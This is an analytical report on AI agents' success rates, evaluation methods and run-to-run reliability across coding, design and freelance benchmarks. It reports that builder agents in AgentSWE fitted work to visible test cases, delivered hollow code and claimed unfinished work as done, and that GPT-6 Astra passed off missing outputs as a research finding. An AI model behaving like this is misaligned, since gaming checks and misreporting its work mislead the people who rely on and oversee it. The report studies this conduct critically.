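The share of tests passed gives a company a rough idea of how much work is left for its programmers. The share of assignments completed is more useful for deciding whether to use an agent's work unchanged. Neither measure is exact. A job that passes 60% of its tests may need another afternoon of work or have to be redone from scratch, depending on which tests fail.

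Strict grading also becomes harsher as jobs grow, because larger jobs tend to have more tests and any of them may be faulty. Suppose one test in a hundred wrongly rejects valid work. A correct solution to a small job with two tests would nearly always pass, but a correct solution to a job with 50 tests would fail about 40% of the time. Some of the 93 assignments that GPT-6 Astra failed may therefore be acceptable. But passing every test doesn't prove that the work is good, as METR's study of maintainers showed. The 8% figure is therefore best treated as a low rate with a wide margin of error.

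### Two visible examples, six hidden ones

Agents in SWE-CoWork never saw the tests, but many real users give agents specific targets, such as a couple of worked examples. An agent can get those examples right without completing the rest of the task.

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on 25 tasks that involve building or improving other agents. Ten start from an empty folder and require a complete agent, such as one that translates scientific PDFs or proves theorems. Another ten require adding features to an existing agent such as OpenHands or Aider, and the last five require raising a working agent's score on a benchmark.

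For the first twenty jobs, the builder gets a written requirement and two example cases. It can submit its work repeatedly within a fixed budget, and each time it receives scores and a summary of its results on those two cases. No person corrects it, but the outside feedback makes this iterated use, which should be easier than a single-shot job. When the builder stops, Wang and colleagues freeze its work and run it on six unseen cases, which cover things that the written requirement asks for but the two examples leave out.

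A language model scores each case out of 100 against a list of criteria drawn from the requirement. A delivered agent that doesn't start, runs out of time or produces no readable output gets zero.

The strongest builders averaged 19.1 on complete agents and 31.6 on added features. On the five improvement jobs, Wang and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each builder closed. Raising an agent's score from 40 to 43, for example, closes 3 of the 60 missing points, or 5%. No builder averaged more than 5%, and 12 of the 25 runs ended with an agent no better than the original.

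The clearest result comes from the builders that finished with 90 or more on the two visible cases. The complete agents they delivered averaged 9.9 on the six hidden cases. That figure is partial credit out of 100, so it doesn't mean that one case in ten passed. Selecting runs with high visible scores favours lucky ones, so some drop was likely, but luck can hardly explain a drop of at least 80 points.

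Wang and colleagues read the runs to find out what went wrong. Some builders fitted their work to the two examples and neglected the clauses that neither covered. Others delivered what the paper calls "hollow runtimes", code that looks complete but does nothing useful when it runs. Builders also claimed to have finished work that their own logs showed was unfinished. Giving the builders more examples, a prescribed design, an instruction to test or more time per case changed the scores, but the hidden results stayed low.

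AgentSWE is deliberately hard. Wang and colleagues based the tasks on real open-source agents and then added capabilities to make them more difficult, so builders might do better on an ordinary customer's request. All the delivered agents in a group of tasks had to run on the same fixed language model, whatever model had built them. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the task materials, graded the complete agents and was itself one of the builders. This is not ideal, though if it helped any builder, it probably helped GPT-5.6 Sol. None of this explains why the same delivered agents did so well on the cases their builders could see.

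### Size and vagueness together

Success rates above 90% without partial credit come from short tasks with clear instructions. On the curve with a 12-hour horizon, agents reach these rates only on tasks that take a person less than about 18 minutes. Longer tasks usually have vaguer instructions too, since few people write down everything they want from a week of work, so most comparisons between benchmarks can't separate the effect of length from the effect of vague instructions.

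SWE-CoWork tested GPT-6 Astra on the same assignments with and without the full requirements. The model missed about 37% of the target tests when it had to find the requirements itself, and about 21% when it had them all from the start. By this rough measure, a little over two-fifths of the missed tests came from failing to find out what the company wanted, and the rest from failing to build what it had already read.

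Agents can also break working code when their instructions are vague. *SWE-DIVE* (2026) ran a preliminary trial on 11 tasks in which agents worked for simulated users with different habits. When the users changed their minds or set few limits, the agents more often broke something that had worked before. Eleven tasks are too few to estimate the effect reliably, but it matters to anyone adding to a program that customers already use, because tests written only for the new feature would miss the damage.

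## How often is unaided design and professional work good enough to use?

A program can check whether a parking website takes a payment, but a person has to judge whether a map is too cluttered to read or a business plan would convince a lender. Grading by hand is slow and expensive, so far fewer figures exist for design and professional work than for programming. The two most informative sets come from Epoch AI, which tests models on its own staff's work, and the Remote Labor Index, a collection of paid freelance projects.

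### Eleven tasks at Epoch AI

In October 2026, Epoch AI's researchers gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and research project planning. Each model got about as much context as a new hire would, along with a workspace and its own Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

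Staff then graded the results by hand against a rubric of the criteria they would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%, but that Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back all of the work if an employee had submitted it. Similarly, the best agents in SWE-CoWork passed most of the tests but completed few assignments.

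With only 11 tasks, an agent whose true success rate on such tasks was 20% would still fail all 11 about 9% of the time.

The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst where they had to exercise judgement or pick up a pattern from examples. For one graphic, the models received many examples of Epoch AI's style, but Fable 5.1 produced a crowded chart with too much information, while a staff designer given the same task drew a clean, simple one. The models could also suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

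GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake in a pilot experiment on other language models. It set their output limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. A reader who saw only the write-up would probably have believed the finding.

Fable 5.1 can now make an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time, so Hong and colleagues dropped that task from the test, and Epoch AI has partly automated it in its daily work. This is good evidence that models can meet the staff's standard. However, the 65% average leaves out this success, and it will understate progress if Epoch AI keeps removing tasks once models can do them.

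Hong published another round on 17 November with Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. None of the six met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's general index of capability. In an earlier experiment, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to hand over tasks from Ho's own job to models. They failed all of the tasks, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade.

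### Freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It contains 240 projects from 23 fields, including video, architecture, product design, audio and web applications. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, 358 verified freelancers on the platform Upwork supplied the projects, and the typical one took a professional 11.5 hours. A few very long projects raised the average to 28.9 hours.

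Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The agent gets the brief and the files. Human evaluators compare its work with the professional's and accept it only if they judge it at least as good by the standards of a reasonable paying client. The automation rate is the share of projects for which they accept the agent's work.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the rates for the newer models. The counts below express each rate as a number of projects.

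| Agent | Automation rate | Projects accepted, of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The best rate rose more than sixfold in under a year. With 240 projects, chance could move Fable 5's figure by about five percentage points either way, and the five-project gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 may also be due to chance. An earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 also circulates. It comes from a test that US export controls interrupted after 218 of the 240 projects, and the rate would have been 14.6% if every missing project had failed.

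The rise probably came from better setups as well as better models. The Center for AI Safety ran the three newest models in stronger harnesses, on a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional applications, for up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent as a critic, which opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the work with the brief. The first agent revises until the critic accepts the work or the budget runs out. The work is still unaided because no person corrects it, but it is checked more than a single agent's work would be.

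Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is easier to interpret because both had the critic and the same harness. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and Opus 4.8 had $50, but Fable 5 also costs more to run, and the Center for AI Safety chose the limits so that few projects would reach them. Most of the doubling therefore probably came from the model.

The agents' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a professional needed for a project increased, so the Center for AI Safety concluded that it could not sensibly calculate time horizons for this work. Transcribing a piece of music is quick for a skilled person but still beyond the models, while some digital art that would take a person hours takes the models minutes. The type of work is therefore a better guide than its length to whether an agent can do a job.

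The projects in the Remote Labor Index are also tidier than a job inside a company. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that agents could take over a whole profession.

### Why an AI judge gave scores two or three times too high

Paying people to inspect 240 projects for every new model is costly, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an agent that inspected both versions of the work and decided whether a client would accept the model's version. Its designers set its threshold so that it accepted about 3% of the work of four older models, as the human evaluators had.

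They then applied the judge to two models it had never judged. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where people accepted 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people accepted 8.33%. The judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it can help track progress from one model to the next, but it overstated how often the work was usable by a factor of two to three.

In one example, a client supplied a scanned floor plan and wanted a cleaned-up plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it had used an image generator, and the three-dimensional model the picture was supposed to be based on was crude and malformed. To notice this, a judge has to open the model in the right software and look around it, which agents are still bad at. Newer language models probably also make work that looks better at first glance, so a threshold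 set on older, plainer work lets more of it through.

Many published scores for professional work come from AI graders, and this result is a reason to check how each grader's decisions compare with human decisions on work by the newest models.

### Graphics, objects, interfaces and hardware

There is little good evidence on design itself, and much of it consists of single examples. The Center for AI Safety shows three projects alongside the professional's work. Each AI version is what one agent delivered after its critic had finished, with no indication that anyone chose the best of several runs.

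In the first, a client wanted a new version of an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. This required an exact three-dimensional computer-aided design (CAD) model that a jeweller could work from, and realistic pictures. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier models' attempts, but on close inspection the small claws that hold the stone were rounded and carelessly made. In the second, a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, the newer models' animation was smoother and better timed to the voice-over. In the third, the floor plan, Fable 5's drawings were the most accurate of the three models'. A client would not have accepted any of Fable 5's three deliverables as finished work.

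The best evidence on user interfaces is weaker still. The newsletter review *Astra is worth the fuss. We’re still keeping Fable* praises GPT-6 Astra for designs that its writers wanted to keep. It also reports that the model tended to add text and interface elements that the task didn't need, and that Fable 5.1 did better on complicated apps. Designs that reviewers wanted to keep are closer to the best of several attempts than to a typical one, so a founder can't infer from them how often the first design will be good enough. The unneeded elements resemble the crowded chart at Epoch AI, where the model also included too much.

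In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), who writes about using AI at work, describes asking Fable 5.2 for the most impressive thing it could make to accompany its own launch. In a single attempt, with no further feedback, the model made a video that Mollick judged to be about the level of a human expert. The instruction let the model choose a subject that suited it, whereas a freelancer's client usually fixes the subject, length and voice-over in advance.

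Hardly any success rates have been published for hardware design. *GDPx*, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, includes chip design and hardware design among its 11 fields, and 14 specialist suppliers helped write its 206 tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but call it bad at software engineering. A model's overall rank is therefore a poor guide to its performance in any one field, and a ranking by itself doesn't show whether an engineer could build the circuit a model designed.

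### Code that passes its tests and still gets turned down

The gap between passing tests and being good enough to use is clearest in programming, because researchers can apply both standards to the same work. METR did this on a small scale in August 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It picked one run at random for each task and scored it with the project's tests. Reviewers then judged whether the project could merge the whole change without substantial extra work.

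None of the four changes that had passed their tests met that standard. With a sample this small, that would happen about a fifth of the time even if a third of such changes were acceptable.

METR's later study of maintainers covered 296 changes, so its estimate is more dependable. On average, the share of changes that maintainers would merge was 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests. The gap may also be widening, because maintainers' ratings seemed to improve more slowly than test scores, though METR considers this finding weaker.

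Several newer benchmarks grade work by the maintainers' standard. For FrontierCode, which Cognition published in June 2026, more than 20 open-source maintainers each spent over 40 hours preparing tasks, according to AI Beat (2026). They also wrote the rubrics, which cover whether a change works and whether it breaks anything else. A patch can lose marks for changing files it should have left alone or for including tests that would never catch a later fault.

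Scores under this stricter standard are lower but rising quickly. Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained* gives figures from Anthropic for FrontierCode's hardest tasks, on which Fable 5 scored 29.3%, Opus 4.8 13.4% and GPT-5.5 5.7%. The three models rank in the same order on the Remote Labor Index, where Fable 5 also scored about twice as high as Opus 4.8. This is some reason to think the two benchmarks measure a common improvement, even though one covers code and the other mostly design.

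### Are the human judges too strict?

People may mark the agents' work down because a machine made it, or because they want things that weren't in the instructions. If so, all the human judgements above would be too low.

METR's maintainers reviewed each change without knowing who or what had written it, which deals with the first worry. LeadDev notes that they still rejected about a third of the human-written changes, all of which had passed the tests. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by the 68% rate for human changes. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, the adjusted figure is 34/68, or 50%. In this example, maintainers reject 66 of every 100 changes, and the adjustment attributes about 16 of those rejections to strict or inconsistent reviewing and the other 50 to the model.

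The adjustment is imperfect because the human changes had been reviewed before the projects merged them, while the agents' changes were first drafts. That difference could explain some of the remaining gap, and a human's first draft might also score below 68%. Settling this would require grading people's unreviewed drafts in the same blind way.

The Decoder reports that many of the maintainers' rejections were for basic functional failures. If the maintainers had simply been demanding more polish than the task asked for, nearly all the rejections would have been about quality.

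Graders also apply standards that the instructions leave out. This is often fair in professional work, where an employee would also be expected to follow existing conventions. An agent can see a program's conventions in its code, and the models Epoch AI tested had many examples of the house style. Real requests also tend to be less detailed than benchmark tasks. *Saving SWE-Bench* (2025) rewrote formal problem reports as the short messages people send to coding assistants, based on records of real use. It found that the formal versions overstated some models' ability by more than 50% on public benchmarks and by roughly 10% to 16% on a private one. Adding every unspoken expectation to the instructions would make the grading fairer to the agent, but the results would be less useful to a business that wants to know how the agent will handle ordinary requests.

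Quality is harder to judge when it depends on professional taste. In GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of office work, human experts agreed only about 70% of the time on which of two pieces of work was better, according to the podcast Justified Posteriors. One evaluator's verdict on a single advertisement or floor plan is therefore weak evidence of its quality.

Random disagreement among evaluators can't explain a low automation rate, because it raises low rates. Suppose evaluators mistakenly accept 5% of bad projects and reject 5% of good ones. Since most of an agent's projects are bad, they will wrongly accept more projects than they wrongly reject. Fable 5's measured 15.8% would then correspond to a true rate of about 12%.

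Consistently strict judging would lower the Remote Labor Index rate, which, unlike METR's, isn't adjusted for strictness. The agent has to match a finished professional job, which a second competent freelancer wouldn't always do either. If a second freelancer matched the first on 70% of the projects, dividing by that share, as METR does, would raise Fable 5's rate from 15.8% to about 23%. Strict judging could explain the whole gap between 15.8% and 100% only if professionals failed to meet one another's standard about five times out of six.

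## If an agent succeeds once, how likely is it to succeed again?

If an agent builds a good parking site and the founder orders the same site again from the same instruction, the second attempt is usually more likely to succeed than the agent's average suggests. The first success is evidence that the agent can do this job. Across a set of tasks, the chance that a second attempt succeeds after a first success is exactly pass^2 divided by pass@1. For the three invented agents that all average 60%, this chance is 60% for agent A, 100% for agent B and 75% for agent C.

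### What happened when testers ran the same tasks again

*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) ran GLM-5.1 five times on each of 32 Java programming jobs. Each job combined one of 16 scenarios with one of two simulated users, one relaxed and the other mildly hostile. The relaxed user could step in when something had clearly failed, so these attempts got slightly more help than single-shot use allows.

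The agent attempted 32 jobs five times each. It passed the automatic checks every time on 15 jobs, sometimes on 16 and never on one, for a total of 116 passes in 160 runs (72.5%). Based on pairs of runs on the same job, the chance that a success would be followed by another was 82%. The average score across all the jobs varied by only about one point out of 100 between the five rounds, so it did not show this instability.

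METR found a similar split in GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to GPT-5's 50% time horizon. The agent always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, then pass@1 is 0.50, and over eight attempts:

pass@8 = 1/3 + 1/3 × (1 − 0.5^8) = 0.67

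pass^8 = 1/3 + 1/3 × 0.5^8 = 0.33

If GPT-5 succeeds at a task once, it has an 83% chance of succeeding again. "Always" here means in all six runs, which doesn't guarantee success on later runs. An agent with a 90% chance of success on a task would pass all six about half the time.

Repeating a task more times reveals more of the instability. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, with 20 attempts at each. The set-up resembles τ-bench's, and the simulated customer gives some details only when the agent asks.

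Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a round of testing in which 12 models attempted the same tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 65.4% of its attempts. It passed all 20 attempts on 128 tasks, none on 45, and some but not all on the remaining 334.

The last column of this table is pass^20 divided by pass@1. This is the chance that an agent that succeeds once at a task also succeeds on all of its next 19 attempts.

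| Model | pass@1 | pass^20 | Chance of 19 more successes after one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.3% | 39% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 31% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.9% | 13.8% | 36% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 37.7% | 3.2% | 8% |

Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K2.6 have nearly the same average success rate. Kimi-K2.6 solved 84% of the tasks at least once, compared with 70% for Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.6 was over four times as likely to succeed on all 20 attempts.

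Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, repeated runs on two harder sets of tasks. One was Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional tasks that scripts grade against experts' work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed five runs on each of 87 tasks. It passed 24 tasks at least once and 12 of those all five times.

The other set was Terminal-Bench, 66 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Tests then check the result. Five agents had 180 first-run passes in total. In 112 of these cases (62%), the agent also passed every later run, and in the other 68 it failed at least one. The chance of passing the very next run is therefore between 62% and 89%. It would be 89% if all 180 cases had the same chance of a repeat pass, and 62% if the agents failed every later run in the other 68.

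Claude Fable 5.1 passed 43 of the Terminal-Bench tasks on its first run and Claude Opus 5 passed 34, but each passed 22 in all five runs. Fable 5.1 was clearly ahead on the usual single-run score, but the two were level for someone who needs an agent to succeed every time.

Sediqin and colleagues also found that, among the tasks from Agents' Last Exam whose results varied, those with a pass on record scored between 0.12 and 0.31 lower on average when repeated, on a scale from 0 to 1. Tasks with a failure on record tended to score higher when repeated. These changes nearly cancel in an overall average, so a benchmark score can be stable even though the individual successes in it are partly luck.

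### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University made the most thorough attempt to measure all this separately from average success, and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

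The agents worked on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions for a general assistant, which require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The other was τ-bench's airline service desk, limited to the 26 tasks (of 50) that an earlier check had found free of errors. Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. Rabanser and colleagues then changed the conditions:

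- GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each instruction. In one, a traveller who wanted to leave after 11 AM became someone who was "not a morning person".
- Software made tools fail at random, with timeouts, server errors and garbled replies.
- Tools returned the same data in a different format, for example with "2:00 PM" in place of "14:00:00".
- After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its own answer from 0 to 100.

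From these runs they calculated twelve metrics, all on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether runs of the same task all succeed or all fail |
| | Types of action | Whether runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
| | Order of actions | Whether runs take their actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How steady cost, time and number of calls are |
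| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with failing tools, as a share of normal accuracy |
| | Environment | Accuracy with changed formats, as a share of normal accuracy |
| | Prompt | Accuracy on reworded instructions, as a share of normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether 80% confidence means 80% success |
| | Discrimination | How often a success got a higher confidence rating than a failure |
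| | Brier score | One minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations were when they happened |

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and the Brier score to get an overall reliability score. They leave out safety because an average could hide a rare disaster.

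Outcome consistency, the metric closest to this section's question, is the mean over tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded. If the agent rebooks a flight correctly in four runs out of five, p is 0.8 and the task scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. Three out of five scores 0.04, while five out of five and none out of five both score 1. By this formula, GLM-5.1's results on the 32 Java jobs have an outcome consistency of 0.59. The zero point is slightly misleading, because with only five runs a task that succeeds purely by coin toss scores 0.2 on average.

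An earlier version of the paper mistakenly gave every task a 0 for outcome consistency unless all its runs agreed, so older figures are too low. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains the correction. On the corrected leaderboard, scores run from 0.55 to 0.87.

A high score doesn't mean an agent is good. The agent with the lowest accuracy on the leaderboard, 16.7%, has an outcome consistency of 0.80 because it fails so regularly. The score becomes more useful in combination with accuracy. Since the average of p(1 − p) is (1 − consistency)/4, and a factor of 5/4 corrects for having only five runs, the chance that a success will be followed by another is about

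1 − (5/4) × (1 − consistency) / (4 × accuracy)

This gives 63% for the least accurate agent and about 92% to 95% for the four most accurate, which succeed on 75% to 80% of tasks. Those higher rates are good for a second attempt but too low for a job that repeats every day.

### What Princeton found, and how much weight it can bear

Over the 24 months that the models span, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

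Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models, so an agent's average confidence is now closer to its average success rate. Agents did not improve similarly at telling which of their answers were wrong. On τ-bench, most agents' confidence ratings didn't indicate which tasks they had got right, though those of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did so modestly. A customer-service manager therefore can't simply ask the agent which of its cases need a second look.

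Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to do a task. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order.

Some of the slow progress comes from how the score works. Robustness makes up a third of the overall score, and most agents, including weak ones, already scored above 0.9 on it, so that third had little room to rise. The faults used to test robustness were also mild. The published pseudocode makes one tool call in five fail but retries it up to three times, with rising odds of recovery, so only about 2% of calls should end in an error that the agent has to handle. A harsher test might have separated the agents better, in either direction.

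Rabanser and colleagues also acknowledge that they used two benchmarks with only one harness for each, that a language model judged the safety violations, and that their choice of metrics is partly subjective. They set the temperature to zero where they could, which probably makes some agents look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use. The main finding still seems right to me for GAIA and τ-bench, but two benchmarks are weak evidence for a claim about agents in general.

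### Why identical requests end differently

Attempts differ even when the temperature is set to zero, which removes the random draws by making the model always take the most likely word. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which a chip adds numbers can change the last digits of the result. On a calculator that keeps three digits, 1,000 − 1,000 + 0.1 is 0.1, but 1,000 + 0.1 − 1,000 is 0. The order can depend on how many other customers' requests the server is handling at the time. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and that can change the rest of the attempt.

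Rabanser and colleagues attribute the variation they saw at temperature zero to effects like these. They couldn't measure how large the effect is in the newest models, because reasoning models (which write out long working before they answer) don't let users set the temperature and so ran with their normal randomness.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested this more directly on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. They ran three small open models at temperature zero, with software that keeps other requests from affecting the arithmetic. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third, a version of Qwen. For every model, that share was still noticeably lower than the average share solved per run, so something other than the model's random draws was also making runs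 differ.

One possible reason that results differ between runs is the computer the agent works on. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues changed the desktop's appearance in ways irrelevant to the task, then made the instructions clearer and gave agents plans based on their own earlier runs. The table shows the share of tasks that stronger models solved in all three runs.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
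|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the desktop | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Clearer instructions and a plan from earlier runs | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

GPT-5 dropped about four percentage points after cosmetic changes, and Claude dropped about five and a half. Kimi was already so inconsistent that the changes made no real difference.

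Clearer instructions helped all three models. Many of the original tasks had more than one sensible reading, and the grader accepted only one. An agent that picks a reading at random will pass some runs and fail others, even if it carries out each reading perfectly. If the founder asks for "monthly passes" without saying whether a pass lasts a calendar month or 30 days, the agent may well choose differently on two attempts.

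Part of that gain came from a higher average success rate, so the more useful measure here is how often one success was followed by two more. With clearer instructions, this rose from 79% to 85% for GPT-5 and from 87% to 92% for Claude, but it didn't rise for Kimi. The experiment overstates what a user could achieve, because Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had the grading code when they wrote the clearer instructions. Ordinary users don't have that code and often haven't decided the details of what they want.

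Rewording a task can change whether an agent succeeds, even when the meaning stays the same. On Princeton's leaderboard, agents kept between 76% and 96% of their accuracy when GPT-4o reworded the instructions. Most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, where there are only a few valid ways to change a booking, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues think that on an open-ended task, a slightly different reading of the instructions can lead the agent to a different web search, and that the misunderstanding then grows with each step.

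Agents also choose different plans between runs, and some plans are more fragile than others. Making the agent follow one plan, drawn up in advance, on every run did little for reliability. A plan based on what had worked and failed in earlier runs did better. After two rounds of such planning, GPT-5's chance of two more successes after a first reached 90%. Claude got slightly worse, and Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suspect this is because it often works by writing code, whose effects their method for summarising runs tended to miss. The method also requires someone to identify which earlier runs succeeded, which is easy on a benchmark but takes more work elsewhere.

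In the experiment with fixed plans, agents that started with the same plan still ended up with different results. This is some evidence that differences in the first few steps, when the agent reads the request and settles on an approach, don't fully explain why runs diverge. Those differences could still plausibly contribute, since every later step builds on the early ones.

In the business tasks, agents also seem to run into trouble later in the attempt. In Microsoft's analysis, 77.5% of failed runs contained a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent never properly recovered. An agent may recover from such an error in one attempt and not in another. The simulated customer in these tests, itself a language model, can phrase its replies differently each time, so some of the variation doesn't come from the agent.

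### Does reliability keep pace with capability?

The main objection to measuring reliability separately is that reliability will improve on its own as agents succeed at more tasks. An agent that succeeds at everything is perfectly consistent, and it can be fully confident in every answer without being wrong.

This objection is correct for agents that are nearly perfect, but it doesn't yet apply to most of the work in this report. By the formula for outcome consistency, an agent with accuracy a has a consistency of at least (2a − 1)². At 99% accuracy that minimum is 0.96, which leaves little room for inconsistency. It falls to 0.81 at 95% accuracy and to 0.36 at 80%, which is roughly the accuracy of the best agents in the Princeton study.

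Rabanser and colleagues reply similarly, adding that researchers keep replacing solved benchmarks with harder ones, so agents will probably stay well short of perfect on the benchmarks in use. In *New Paper*, a post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say reliability stops being an issue somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy, at least for agents that act alone where mistakes have serious consequences. They don't think current agents are on course to get there.

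They also say they could be wrong, because extending the trend in their reliability scores as a straight line would bring agents to 100% in three years. They reject the straight line because they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be about as hard as the one before, so going from 99% to 99.9% would take as much work as going from 90% to 99%.

METR is more optimistic. Its 50% and 80% time horizons have grown at very similar rates, and it expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's 80% horizons were about five times shorter than its 50% horizons. The gap was about tenfold for Claude Opus 4.6, but most of that widening came from a few failures on very short tasks. Without them, the gap was between four- and fivefold.

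METR's "reliability" is the success rate on tasks of a given length, whereas the Princeton scores are meant to describe the kinds of failures that remain, separately from the success rate. The two views are still closer than they seem, because METR's curve implies something very like the Princeton group's rule about tenfold cuts. Under the curve fitted to Opus 4.6, cutting failures tenfold on tasks of a fixed length requires a horizon about 46 times as long, or five and a half doublings. At the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, that takes about 20 months. With the steeper curve that results from removing the failures on short tasks, it takes about 13 months.

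If agents succeed on 90% of some kind of task today, they might reach 99% in one to two years and 99.9% in two to three and a half years. This is a rough extrapolation from a curve that METR doesn't trust at 99%, and the estimates are sensitive to how METR fits the curve. In March 2026, METR lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% after fixing one modelling mistake.

Comparisons between older and newer models answer the question more directly, and their results are more encouraging than the Princeton trend. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 have almost the same average on the 507 business tasks, but Opus 5 got all 20 attempts right on nearly twice as many tasks. Because the two models come from different companies, this isn't a clean measure of progress over time. On Terminal-Bench, the share of first-run passes that were repeated in every later run rose from 42% for GPT-5.6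 Sol to 70% for GPT-6.1 Sol, and from 65% for Opus 5 to 72% for Opus 5.5.

Sediqin and colleagues treat the drop in variation as a trend rather than a firm result because each model had between 19 and 47 first-run passes. On Agents' Last Exam, where the work is more varied, Opus 5.5 was less stable than Opus 5.

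## Why does success fall as a job gets longer?

A longer job gives an agent more chances to make a mistake that spoils the result. If an agent gets each of a job's n steps right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the job, it succeeds with probability p^n. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right finishes a 10-step job about 90% of the time, a 70-step job about half the time and a 200-step job 13% of the time.

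The formula is exact only if every step is equally hard, the steps succeed or fail independently, and the agent never repairs a mistake. Building a parking website breaks all of these conditions. Taking card payments is harder than writing the contact page. An agent that has misunderstood how bookings work will probably get several pages wrong for the same reason. An agent that tries out the site in a browser often finds and fixes some of its own errors. The formula is still a useful baseline, because the ways real agents depart from it can help explain why they fail.

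### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this idea to METR's time horizons. Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, didn't count steps. The model instead gives an agent a constant chance of failing per minute of human working time. Success then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying sample:

success at a task of length t = (1/2)^(t/h)

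Here h is the agent's half-life, which is the same as METR's 50% horizon. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. For the same reason, an agent with a 50% chance of getting Monday's work right has only a 25% chance of getting both Monday's and Tuesday's right.

The model has only one adjustable number, so the 50% horizon determines all the others. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times as long (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5)), the 90% horizon about a seventh as long, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth as long.

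Ord drew this curve over METR's results for six agents and judged that it fitted about as well as METR's own curve, which has two adjustable numbers, but didn't run a formal statistical comparison. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent METR had tested at the time, the 80% horizon was 0.25 times the 50% horizon. Ord considered this close enough to the curve's 0.32, given the noise in the data.

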